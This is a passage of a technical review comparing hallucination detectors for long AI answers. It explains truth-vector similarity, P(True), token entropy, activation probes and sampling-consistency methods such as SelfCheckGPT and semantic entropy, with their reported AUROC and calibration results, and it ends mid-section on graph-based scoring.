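# Hallucination detectors for long AI answers: sampling checks and learned probes compared with single-token methods

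## Why errors in long answers are hard to find and how detectors are scored

Hallucination detection is the task of finding statements in a language model's output that are false or that the document supplied to the model does not support. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that most research up to 2025 used short factual questions. Each question got a reply of a sentence or two, which received a single verdict. A longer answer, such as a biography or a medical explanation, may contain dozens of statements, nearly all of them true, and the false ones are written as fluently as the rest.

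Single-token methods need the least computation. They compute a score from one position in the text, for example the probability that the model gives to the word "True" after a question about whether an answer is correct. Other methods need more computation. Some sample further answers from the model and check whether they agree with the first, some train small classifiers on the model's internal activations, and some look up each statement. How much the extra computation helps on long text is hard to measure, because the result depends on what a study counts as an error and which pieces of text it grades.

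### False, or merely unsupported

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition covers two kinds of error. If a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia, it makes an error about the world, which anyone can check in an atlas. A model can also make an error relative to a source text, for example by adding something to a summary that the original article does not contain. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls the first kind "open-domain" and the second "closed-domain".

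The added material may even be true. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that the author completed the manuscript in 1797, which the reference text doesn't mention. A fact-checker might accept that detail, but someone comparing the answer with the reference text has to flag it.

Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) uses "intrinsic" hallucination for output that conflicts with the input and "extrinsic" hallucination for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. Under that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The distinction is real, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) is right that the choice of definition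 shapes what a benchmark measures. But the distinction is hard to apply because outsiders cannot search the training data of most commercial models. A broader definition is more useful for judging detectors. It counts as a hallucination any content that a model states as fact and that is false or not supported by the supplied source text.

### Tokens, hidden states and probes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the numbers, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so an answer of 150 tokens produces 4,800 hidden states.

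A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states, such as whether a claim is true. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a weighted sum:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from text that they have already labelled, then adjust w and b until p is high for the false items and low for the true ones. Training the probe does not change the model, and calculating p takes very little compute next to running it. A probe needs labels for training and access to the hidden states, which companies that sell a model through a web interface generally do not share.

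The argument for reading only the last token's hidden state is that it can in principle carry information about the whole answer, because each layer draws on earlier tokens. But a detector that reduces this state to one number cannot show where an error is, such as the third date in the second paragraph.

### Four sizes of unit

This invented sentence contains one error: "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and taught at the University of Vienna." Curie taught in Paris, but the rest is true. A detector could score this text in units of four different sizes.

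The smallest unit is the token, or the entity span, which is the run of tokens that names a person, place, date, number or citation. A detector that works at this level would ideally flag only "University of Vienna", and it can do so while the model is still writing. The weakness of this approach is that the error can lie in the link between entities. The University of Vienna exists, but the answer wrongly connects Curie to it. Some errors of this kind have no single name or date for a detector to flag.

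The next unit is the atomic claim, a short statement that somebody can check on its own. The sentence yields about five: born in Warsaw, born in 1867, won the physics prize, won the chemistry prize, taught at Vienna. A language model usually does the splitting after the answer is finished, which takes extra computation. Splitting seems reliable enough. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that made no sense without their context.

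Software can easily split text into sentences, but the Curie sentence then gets a single label, "wrong", even though four of its five claims are true. Giving the whole response one label has the same problem on a larger scale.

A single label works well for short questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* sorts replies to questions with one right answer into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, and little is lost by it. With length the scheme breaks down, and the arithmetic is simple. If each of n claims is right with probability q, and the claims are independent, the chance that the whole answer is free of error is q^n. For 25 claims at 0.95 each:

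0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

So a model that gets 95% of its claims right produces an error-free 25-claim answer only about 28% of the time. Even a short answer can contain that many claims. In Bouchard and colleagues' data, the average answer held between 22 and 32 claims in four to six sentences, or roughly 80 to 155 words. Most answers of this length contain an error, and knowing that an answer contains one gives a reader hardly any indication of which part to distrust. Raising accuracy to 99% per claim increases the error-free share to 78%, but the share falls to 37% for answers four times as long.

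Treating errors as independent is a simplification, and the same data show how far off it is. In biographies by Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, 72% of claims were correct. Sentences contained about five claims each, so if errors were independent, about 20% of sentences would be wholly correct (0.72 to the fifth power). In fact, 46% were. Errors must therefore cluster, at least in part because extracted claims overlap. For example, "was a pilot on the mission" and "was a pilot on the mission in 1969" tend to be wrong together. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a small study of questions about supplied documents, also found clustering, with all the hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses. The pattern is not universal. In the legal answers that *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) examined, most faulty answers had exactly one unsupported claim, and very few had eight or more.

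Errors often bunch together, so the 28% figure is too pessimistic for many real answers. But a single label for the whole answer still doesn't distinguish one wrong claim in 25 from ten. Even modest differences in length seem to matter. On the Arabic questions of *HalluScore* (2026), Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet averaged 22 to 25 words per answer and had higher rates of partly wrong answers than GPT-5 and o3, which averaged 5 to 8 words.

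Published error rates also depend on whether they count claims or responses. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 12.7% of the o3 model's claims were wrong, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%, which are close because the response rate leaves out minor errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also used a response-level rate, but it counted any error and was measured on conversations that users had flagged as faulty, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 rate.

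### AUROC, recall and calibration

Most detectors give each item a score, and a higher score means an error is more likely. Papers usually summarize how good the scores are with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC in some papers). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

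Suppose two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a false claim with a true one. The false claim has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 with 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a user has to pick one. Detectors are therefore also scored by recall at a fixed false positive rate. Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of correct items that it wrongly flags. For example, researchers can set the threshold so that the detector flags 10% of correct items, then measure the share of errors it catches. Two detectors with equal AUROC can differ in recall at the same false positive rate. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues tested two uncertainty scores that both had an AUROC of 0.71.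 At a 10% false positive rate, one caught 30% of the invented entities and the other caught 39%.

The user's experience also depends on how many errors the answer contains. For example, a detector might check 100 claims with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate, which is about what the best probes in that study reach on long text.

| | 20 of 100 claims false | 5 of 100 claims false |
|---|---|---|
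| False claims caught | 14 | 3 or 4 |
| False claims missed | 6 | 1 or 2 |
| True claims flagged by mistake | 8 | 9 or 10 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 64% | 27% |

With 20 false claims, the detector catches 0.7 × 20 = 14 and raises 0.1 × 80 = 8 false alarms. With 5 false claims, it catches 3.5 on average and raises 9.5 false alarms, so nearly three in four of its flags are wrong. Its detection rate and false positive rate are the same in both columns, and its AUROC can be too. As models improve, they make fewer false claims, as in the right-hand column, so a detector has to lower its false positive rate to stay equally useful.

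Longer answers are also more likely to trigger false alarms. This detector has a false positive rate of 10%, so if false alarms were independent, an answer with 25 true claims would avoid being flagged only 7% of the time (0.9^25). A 10% rate may be tolerable for one trivia answer, but a system that withholds any answer with a flag would withhold nearly all answers of this length.

Calibration is separate from ranking. When a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives a 0.8 probability of being correct are correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the claims into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of claims that are correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin. An ECE of zero is ideal. The Brier score is the average squared difference between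 the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), and it reflects both calibration and ranking.

A score can rank claims well and still be useless as a probability. One method that Bouchard and colleagues tested builds a graph linking claims to sampled answers and scores each claim with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. On the Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies, it had an AUROC of 0.77, close to the best, and an ECE of 0.71, close to the worst. PageRank values add up to one over the whole graph, so with dozens of claims every score is near zero, even though 72% of the claims are correct. The scores can still be used to decide which claims to check first, but not to tell a patient that a claim is 90% likely to be correct.

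### Where the labels come from, and why scores do not travel

Labels for long answers mostly come from another language model, which checks each claim or entity against Wikipedia or web search results, as in the FActScore and SAFE pipelines. People usually check only a sample of these labels, so the labeling model's mistakes end up in both the training data and the test data.

AUROCs from different papers can't be compared directly, partly because some papers score claims and others score whole sentences. Bouchard and colleagues scored the same Gemini-2.5-Flash biographies both ways. The best claim-level detector reached an AUROC of 0.80, while the best sentence-level detector reached 0.68. A sentence with one false claim in five counts as an error even though most of its content is correct, which makes it harder to distinguish from a correct sentence. Sentence labels are also less reliable.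 A second grading model agreed with the first on 92% of claims from this model but only 82% of sentences.

The dataset affects a detector's AUROC at least as much. One score that Obeso and colleagues tested is entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. With the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 on HealthBench (medical prompts with long answers), 0.74 on LongFact (long factual answers), and 0.94 on TriviaQA (trivia questions). So a detector that scores 0.85 on trivia may well be worse than one that scores 0.75 on medical advice.

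AUROC compares pairs of one error and one correct item, which usually come from different answers. If a test set mixes famous people with obscure ones, a detector can get a good part of its AUROC by treating everything about the obscure people as doubtful, even if it can't pick out the one false claim in a single biography. Comparisons therefore deserve the most weight when they change only the detector and keep the model, answers, unit and labels fixed. Even then, it is useful to check what else separates the errors from the correct items.

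## Scoring truth from a single token

A single-token method can compute its score from the hidden state at one position or from the model's next-token probabilities. These methods need so little compute that a slower detector is worth using only if it performs better. Researchers developed most of them on short statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which causes many of their problems with long answers.

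### Similarity to a truth vector

A truth vector v is a reference vector that stands for truth. The detector compares it with a token's hidden state h, usually through the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(h, v) = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

Here h · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the cosine is 3/5, or 0.6, when h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). A low cosine is treated as a sign of error.

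We can take v from the model's own vocabulary. A language model stores a vector for every token it can write, and in its last step it scores each candidate for the next token by multiplying the final layer's hidden state by that token's vector. Using the stored vector for "true" as v requires no labels or training. But h · v is then, up to rescaling, the model's score for writing "true" as the next word. Almost no text continues "Marie Curie was born in" with "true", so at most positions in a biography there is little reason to expect this score to track the facts.

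Researchers can also learn v from labeled statements. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, average the hidden states of true statements (μ⁺) and of false ones (μ⁻) and take the difference:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

A vector learned this way doesn't have to resemble the vector of any word. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) gave small Llama-2 models questions followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, and recorded how the hidden state at the end of the answer differed from the one at the end of the question. From these differences they extracted one main direction for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, then looked up which vocabulary vectors had the largest product with each. The top ten words for the correct direction included "Correct", "YES" and "Right". Those for the incorrect direction included "False" and "false", but also "Sad", "nearest"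 and the German word "automatisch". "True" was in neither list. Learned directions therefore seem only loosely related to truth words, so a good result for a learned vector is weak evidence that the vector for "true" would work well.

Some reference vectors require more knowledge than a detector would have. *I've got the "Answer"! Interpretation of LLMs Hidden States in Question Answering* (2024) compares an answer's last hidden state with those of correct and incorrect answers to the same question. On average, each answer was more similar to its own group. This comparison requires answers to the same question that someone has already labeled, so it can be used to study a model but not to check a new answer.

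### Asking the model, and reading its probabilities

P(True) is a more direct method. The software shows the model a question with its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "True":

P(True) = p("True" | question, answer, "Is this answer correct?")

This takes one more pass over the text, and the result depends heavily on the model. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built a set of 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities and chemical elements. OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, classified about 54% of them correctly after seeing three solved examples, barely better than guessing. Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, asked newer models for a one-word verdict on the same statements. Llama-3.2-1B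 got 51% right and Llama-3.1-8B got 90%.

P(True) does less well when the model answers questions in its own words. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and 0.62 on math problems. For Mistral-7B, the math figure was 0.48, no better than chance. P(True) also gives a long answer only one score, so it can't show where an error is.

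Token probability and entropy need no extra question, because the model computes the next-token probabilities anyway while it writes. For a token x that follows some context, the scores are:

surprisal = −log p(x | context)

entropy = −Σ p(w | context) log p(w | context)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Surprisal depends only on the probability of the token the model wrote, while entropy depends on the whole distribution. Suppose the model gives probability 0.5 to the token it writes. The surprisal is then 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If the other half of the probability goes to a single token, the entropy is also 0.69. If that half is spread over 50 tokens at 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65.

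Both scores measure uncertainty about the next token, which can be high for reasons unrelated to truth. A model may split its probability between "physicist" and "scientist" when both are right. Multiplying the token probabilities over a whole sentence also penalizes longer sentences. In one of Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT-6.7B gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans".

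A statement's probability can even be negatively correlated with its truth. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's log probability under Llama-2-70B and whether it was true. The correlation was 0.85 for statements that place a city in a country, but −0.63 after they inserted "not", because the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France.

### A probe on the last token

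Azaria and Mitchell's own detector, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), replaces the reference vector with a trained classifier. After the language model processes a statement, the classifier takes the 4,096 numbers in the last token's hidden state at one chosen layer and outputs a probability that the statement is true. The classifier is a small neural network with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Unlike a cosine with one vector, it can combine many directions in the hidden state.

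Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to make sure that it was not just learning what true sentences about cities look like. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. With Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 92% on cities but 69% on chemical elements.

Most of those statements came from templates filled in from tables. Azaria and Mitchell also tested the classifier on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written itself, and accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The classifier labeled about 70% of these sentences true, when only 49% were. Choosing a new threshold on a held-out 30% of the sentences raised the best layer's accuracy to 71%. The best layer was now the 28th instead of the 20th, and they had no explanation for the change.

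They were also concerned about longer text, because the model processed each sentence alone in their experiments, whereas in a longer response the hidden state builds up over a mixture of correct and incorrect statements. They suggested subtracting the hidden state at the end of the previous statement from the current hidden state, but did not test the idea.

### Where the signal sits

Marks and Tegmark used a technique called patching to investigate why the last token might carry information about a whole statement. Their prompt contained two solved examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They first ran Llama-2-13B on a version with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved every hidden state. Then they ran the "Chicago" version, replaced the hidden state for one token at one layer with the saved one, and let the model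 finish. If this made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", that hidden state mattered. They repeated this for every token and layer.

Three places in the prompt mattered: the city name, where the two prompts differ; the last word of the statement and the period after it; and the end of the prompt, where the hidden states already translate into words like "true". Marks and Tegmark concluded that the model stores the truth of the statement at its last word and period. To support this, they took a truth vector learned from statements about cities and added it to the hidden states there while the model read false statements about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 makes the model as confident in false statements as in true ones, the effect was 0.85. This is good evidence that the model uses the vector. But the experiment tested single short statements, and nothing in it suggests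 that the hidden state at the last period of a long answer captures the truth of all the earlier sentences.

Orgad and colleagues used less tidy text, the free-form answers of four models to questions from ten datasets. They trained linear probes at different positions, including the "exact answer", the tokens that determine whether the response is right, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral-7B on trivia, Winobias (sentences that require matching a pronoun to an occupation) and math problems. A logit is the raw score from which a token's probability is computed.

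| Score | Trivia | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Lowest logit in the response | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe, last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised its score by 0.14 on trivia and 0.18 on math, but with Llama-3-8B the trivia score rose only from 0.81 to 0.83.

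In the row for the end of the question, the probe does about as well as it does at the end of the response, even though the model has not yet written a word. It can only be picking up how likely the model is to get this question right. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) draws a similar distinction. When the question was removed, the truth signal shifted substantially for some answers and stayed stable for others. An estimate of how well a model knows a subject is useful for a short question, but it can't identify the wrong date in a biography.

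Finding the exact answer is also a separate task, for which Orgad and colleagues prompted another model. A long answer contains dozens of exact-answer tokens, and their positions change with every text. Orgad and colleagues proposed probing the most meaningful entities in a summary, but left open-ended tasks for later research.

Even within a single error, a token's position affects how well single-token scores detect it. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied documents, with the unsupported passages labeled token by token. They recomputed the next-token probabilities for four models and sorted the unsupported tokens by their place in the passage. Entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8 for the first token, but every score they tried was only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

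This is probably because the first token narrows down everything after it. If a model wrongly credits a discovery to Niels Bohr, it chooses the person at "Niels", and "Bohr" then follows with near certainty although it is just as wrong. The median unsupported passage was six to eight tokens long, so most tokens in a typical error look normal. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) found the same pattern with a quite different score, the smallest cosine distance between a word in the summary and any word in the source. That distance was highest at the first word of an unsupported passage.

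The result does not carry over directly to probes. Orgad and colleagues' probes worked better on the last token of the exact answer than on the first. This makes sense because a hidden state at the end of a name can reflect the whole name, while entropy reflects a choice only at the token where the model makes it. The best position therefore depends on the score as well as the text. The first-token result was also unstable, varying widely between individual responses.

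### Uncertainty scores on long biographies

*HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty scores directly on long text, using 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. The FActScore project had labeled each atomic claim in these biographies as true or false. GPT-4o mapped the labels onto the words in the text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result. The average biography had 120 labeled units, of which 15% were wrong. The paper calls these units entities, but they include words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct.

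They then computed five scores for each token and averaged them over each unit. Besides surprisal and entropy, they tested three scores that use more context:

- Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) takes the ten most likely alternatives to a token and uses a second model to judge which of them agree with it and which contradict it. Alternatives that do neither drop out, so a choice between unrelated details no longer counts as doubt.
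- SAR multiplies the surprisal of a token by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when that token is missing.
- Focus gives a score of zero to every token that is not a keyword. It combines surprisal and entropy for the others, then adds a share of the scores of the earlier tokens to which the model was attending.

With Llama-3-8B computing the probabilities, the results in *HalluEntity* were as follows. Precision is the share of flags that are correct.

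| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 (area under the precision-recall curve); 0.38 at the best threshold | 0.66 |

These precision and recall figures overstate performance because they use the threshold that worked best on the test data itself. Even with that advantage, in an average biography with 18 wrong units out of 120, surprisal would flag about 74 units to catch 13 errors, and Focus would flag about 31 to catch 12. CCP at its best threshold flags every unit. All five methods did badly on the biographies with the fewest errors, which most resemble the output of a good model. Switching to a larger model from the same family hardly helped, changing the results by less than 0.01 in most cases.

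Function words explain part of this. Words like "on" and "the" are rarely wrong, but a model can still give them low probability when a sentence could continue in many ways. This is clearest at the start of a sentence. Surprisal raised most of its false alarms there and missed most errors towards the end, although only 9% of the first six words in a sentence were wrong, against 36% of the last six. Focus avoids the problem by ignoring function words. That probably accounts for a good part of its lead, because a detector gains AUROC just by ranking names above prepositions. Focus still raised many false alarms among names, for example on the correct film title "A Bronx Tale". Its score of 0.78 is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that it can tell a right name from a wrong one.

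The test is also limited because GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies but other models supplied the probabilities, so the scores don't measure the uncertainty of the model that made the errors. Obeso and colleagues tested models on their own long answers, and probes still substantially outperformed uncertainty scores.

### One vector for many kinds of statement

A truth vector has to work for every kind of claim in an answer, but negated claims are difficult. In Marks and Tegmark's plots for Llama-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, while their negated versions separated along a roughly perpendicular one. They propose that a vector learned only from affirmative statements may partly capture close association, such as that between Beijing and China. This association correlates with truth in affirmative statements like "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood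 in negated ones like "Beijing is not in China".

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. A direction learned from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the detector nearly always ranks a false statement as truer than a true one. Learning the direction from both kinds of statement raised the AUROC on negated ones to 0.954. This failure may do little harm in biographies, which contain few negations, but it matters more in medical advice, where sentences like "do not take this with aspirin" are common.

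Differences between subjects are harder to correct. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of their ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most AUROCs were above 0.5, but this was easy to achieve because they scored a probe that ranked answers backwards as 1 minus its AUROC. The transferred probes rarely beat the lowest logit in the exact answer, which requires no training. Transfer worked best between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. *The Kinematics of Factual Commitment in Llama 3.1 8B*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the truth direction from ordinary factual questions was nearly unrelated to the one from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a cosine of −0.12 between them.

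Marks and Tegmark found much better transfer. In the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish words. But they chose simple, unambiguous statements that the models were very likely to understand. The free answers in Orgad and colleagues' study are closer to what a detector for long text has to judge, so that study's result should carry more weight here.

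Vicidomini also measured how much a detector loses by using a single direction. For pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", he subtracted one hidden state from the other and took the main direction of these differences. He then compared it with a linear probe that was free to use the whole hidden state. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B:

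| Test data | One direction | Full probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 0.638 | 0.841 |

The loss is a modest 0.05 to 0.06 on material of a single kind, but 0.20 on the mixture. Across 14 small models, the loss on CounterFact alone ranged from 0.007 to 0.150 and averaged about 0.08. The last row of the table is probably the most relevant to long answers, which mix dates, places, occupations and causes, though nobody has repeated the measurement on them. Both detectors in this comparison read only the last token, so the loss is an argument against relying on one vector. A full probe at the same position still has all the problems of position described above.

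### The word "true" on long answers

As of December 2026, no published test appears to compare similarity to the literal word "true" with sampling or with whole-response probes on long answers. The closest is a small experiment in an undated George Washington University blog post, *Visualizing Confabulation Detection in Long LLM Responses by Watching Transition Vectors Change*. Its author had helped reproduce Duan and colleagues' results on short answers and wanted to know whether the approach would work on paragraphs.

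The author took 20 pieces of AI-written feedback on doctors' notes and changed the medication advice in each to "I think you prescribe Benadryl", which was wrong for all 20 patients. For each token, the author measured how similar the change in the hidden state was to the model's vector for "True". Similarity seemed to drop at the error in a plot of "Benadryl" and the word just before it, but the average showed no such drop in a plot of a longer stretch of text. The author concluded that "sheer similarity" to "True" was not enough to detect a single wrong word.

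This evidence is thin because the experiment had 20 texts with the same planted error, which the model read but had not written, and the post reports no AUROC. The experiment can't rule out that some version of the method works. It does show that comparing two neighboring tokens can easily mislead, since the score varies from word to word anyway.

The best result for truth words comes from short statements. Lee and Yoshinaga asked models to answer "True" or "False" and recorded the scores of six words, including "True", "Yes" and "Incorrect", at successive layers. A small classifier trained on these scores reached 90.7% accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 90.5% for SAPLMA and 90.0% for the model's plain reply. Lee and Yoshinaga left open-ended text to future work. Their scores come from the one position where the model is about to write "True" or "False", which is also where Marks and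 Tegmark found hidden states that translate into those words. A biography has no such position unless somebody adds a question about it, which makes the method essentially P(True).

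## Sampling further answers and checking whether they agree

Sampling checks don't need hidden states or token probabilities. The software sends the same prompt to the model several more times and compares the new answers with the first. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Most of them should contain a fact the model learned well, but if the model made up a detail, the other answers will probably contain a different detail or none. The share of further answers that support a statement can therefore give a rough estimate of how likely the statement is to be true.

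Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a detector for long answers. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labeled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% of the sentences contained an error. For each passage they sampled 20 more and tried five ways of comparing them with each sentence. The cheapest looks up how rare the sentence's rarest word is in the samples. Two others measure the similarity of sentences and pose multiple-choice questions about the passage. The last two worked best. In one, a trained model estimates whether each sample contradicts the sentence. In the other, a language model reads a sample and the sentence and answers "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether the sample supports the sentence. With N samples, the score from these replies is:

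score(s) = (1/N) Σ xₙ

Here xₙ is 0 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0.5 for anything else, so a high score suggests an error. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would give an area equal to the share of sentences in the class. The third column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its human labels.

| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Ranking passages |
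|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.27 | – |
| Average surprisal under GPT-3 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Highest surprisal under GPT-3 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Rarest word in the samples | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Trained contradiction model | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The two best sampling scores beat the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to its own tokens. It also matters which model supplies the probabilities. When Manakul and colleagues replaced GPT-3's probabilities with LLaMA-30B's, average surprisal scored only 0.75 on false sentences, barely above guessing. This is another reason to be cautious about the *HalluEntity* results, because they used other models' probabilities for text written by GPT-3.5.

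The researchers also replaced the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. With the yes-or-no prompt, this raised the correlation for passages from 0.78 to 0.86. So further answers from the same model can substitute for a source, but they work less well.

### The common procedure

Later methods differ in detail but mostly follow the same steps:

1. Split the first answer, y₀, into sentences or atomic claims.
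2. Sample m more answers, y₁ to yₘ, to the same prompt.
3. Score each sentence or claim s by how well the samples support it.
4. If the user wants one score for the whole answer, combine the scores, usually by averaging them.

Most detectors use an entailment model for the third step. One text entails another if the truth of the first makes the second true. For example, "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" entails "Curie was born in Warsaw". The entailment model reads two texts and returns three probabilities that add up to one: that the first entails the second (p_e), that the two contradict each other (p_c), and that neither is the case. There are three common ways to turn these into a measure of support, η:

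- Entailment: η = p_e
- Non-contradiction: η = 1 − p_c
- Contrasted entailment: η = p_e / (p_e + p_c)

The choice of score matters most when a sample doesn't mention the subject of the claim. Entailment is then near 0 and non-contradiction is near 1. Contrasted entailment divides one small number by the sum of two small numbers, so it can take almost any value between 0 and 1.

### Four ways to score a claim

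The simplest approach compares each claim with every sampled answer as a whole:

c(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ η(yⱼ, s)

In *LUQ*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this formula with contrasted entailment, first on sentences and then on atomic claims. To get one uncertainty score for a prompt, they checked each answer against the others and averaged the results. They tested six models on biographies and correlated the uncertainty score with the share of correct claims in the first answer. The correlation ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro, where −1 would be ideal. For the three models whose token probabilities they could read, the correlation was −0.17 to −0.29 with the probability of the whole answer and −0.72 to −0.78 with LUQ.

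These correlations are calculated across whole answers, so they don't show that the method can find a false sentence within one. Zhang and colleagues also found that answers about obscure people were less accurate and more uncertain, so much of the correlation may come from differences in how well known the people are.

A second approach splits the samples too, and compares each sentence with the best match in each sample:

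c(s) = (1/m) Σⱼ max η(s′, s), taking the maximum over all sentences s′ in yⱼ

Zhang and colleagues proposed checking a claim against each sentence of a sampled answer separately, because entailment models may handle a long text poorly. The drawback is that the support for a claim may be spread over several sentences. If a sample mentions Curie's physics prize in one sentence and her chemistry prize in the next, neither sentence alone entails "Curie won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry".

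The third approach drops the original text and asks the model new questions. It comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. For long text, a language model first writes a question to which the claim is the answer, such as "Where was Marie Curie born?" The original model then answers this question several times. The software puts answers that entail each other into one group, so that "Warsaw" and "She was born in Warsaw" count as the same answer. If n answers fall into groups of size n₁, n₂ and so on, then:

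semantic entropy = −Σₖ (nₖ/n) log(nₖ/n)

If all six answers agree, the entropy is 0. If five mean Warsaw and one means Kraków, it is 0.45, and if three mean Warsaw, two Kraków and one Vienna, it is 1.01. Token entropy also rises when a model's probability is split between two wordings of the same fact, a problem that grouping answers by meaning avoids.

The fourth approach comes from Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*. They collect the distinct claims from all the answers and draw a graph with one node for each claim and one for each answer. An edge links a claim to every answer that entails it. The number of edges at a claim is just the number of answers that support it, as in the first approach. But the graph also contains information about which answers support it, and closeness centrality makes use of that:

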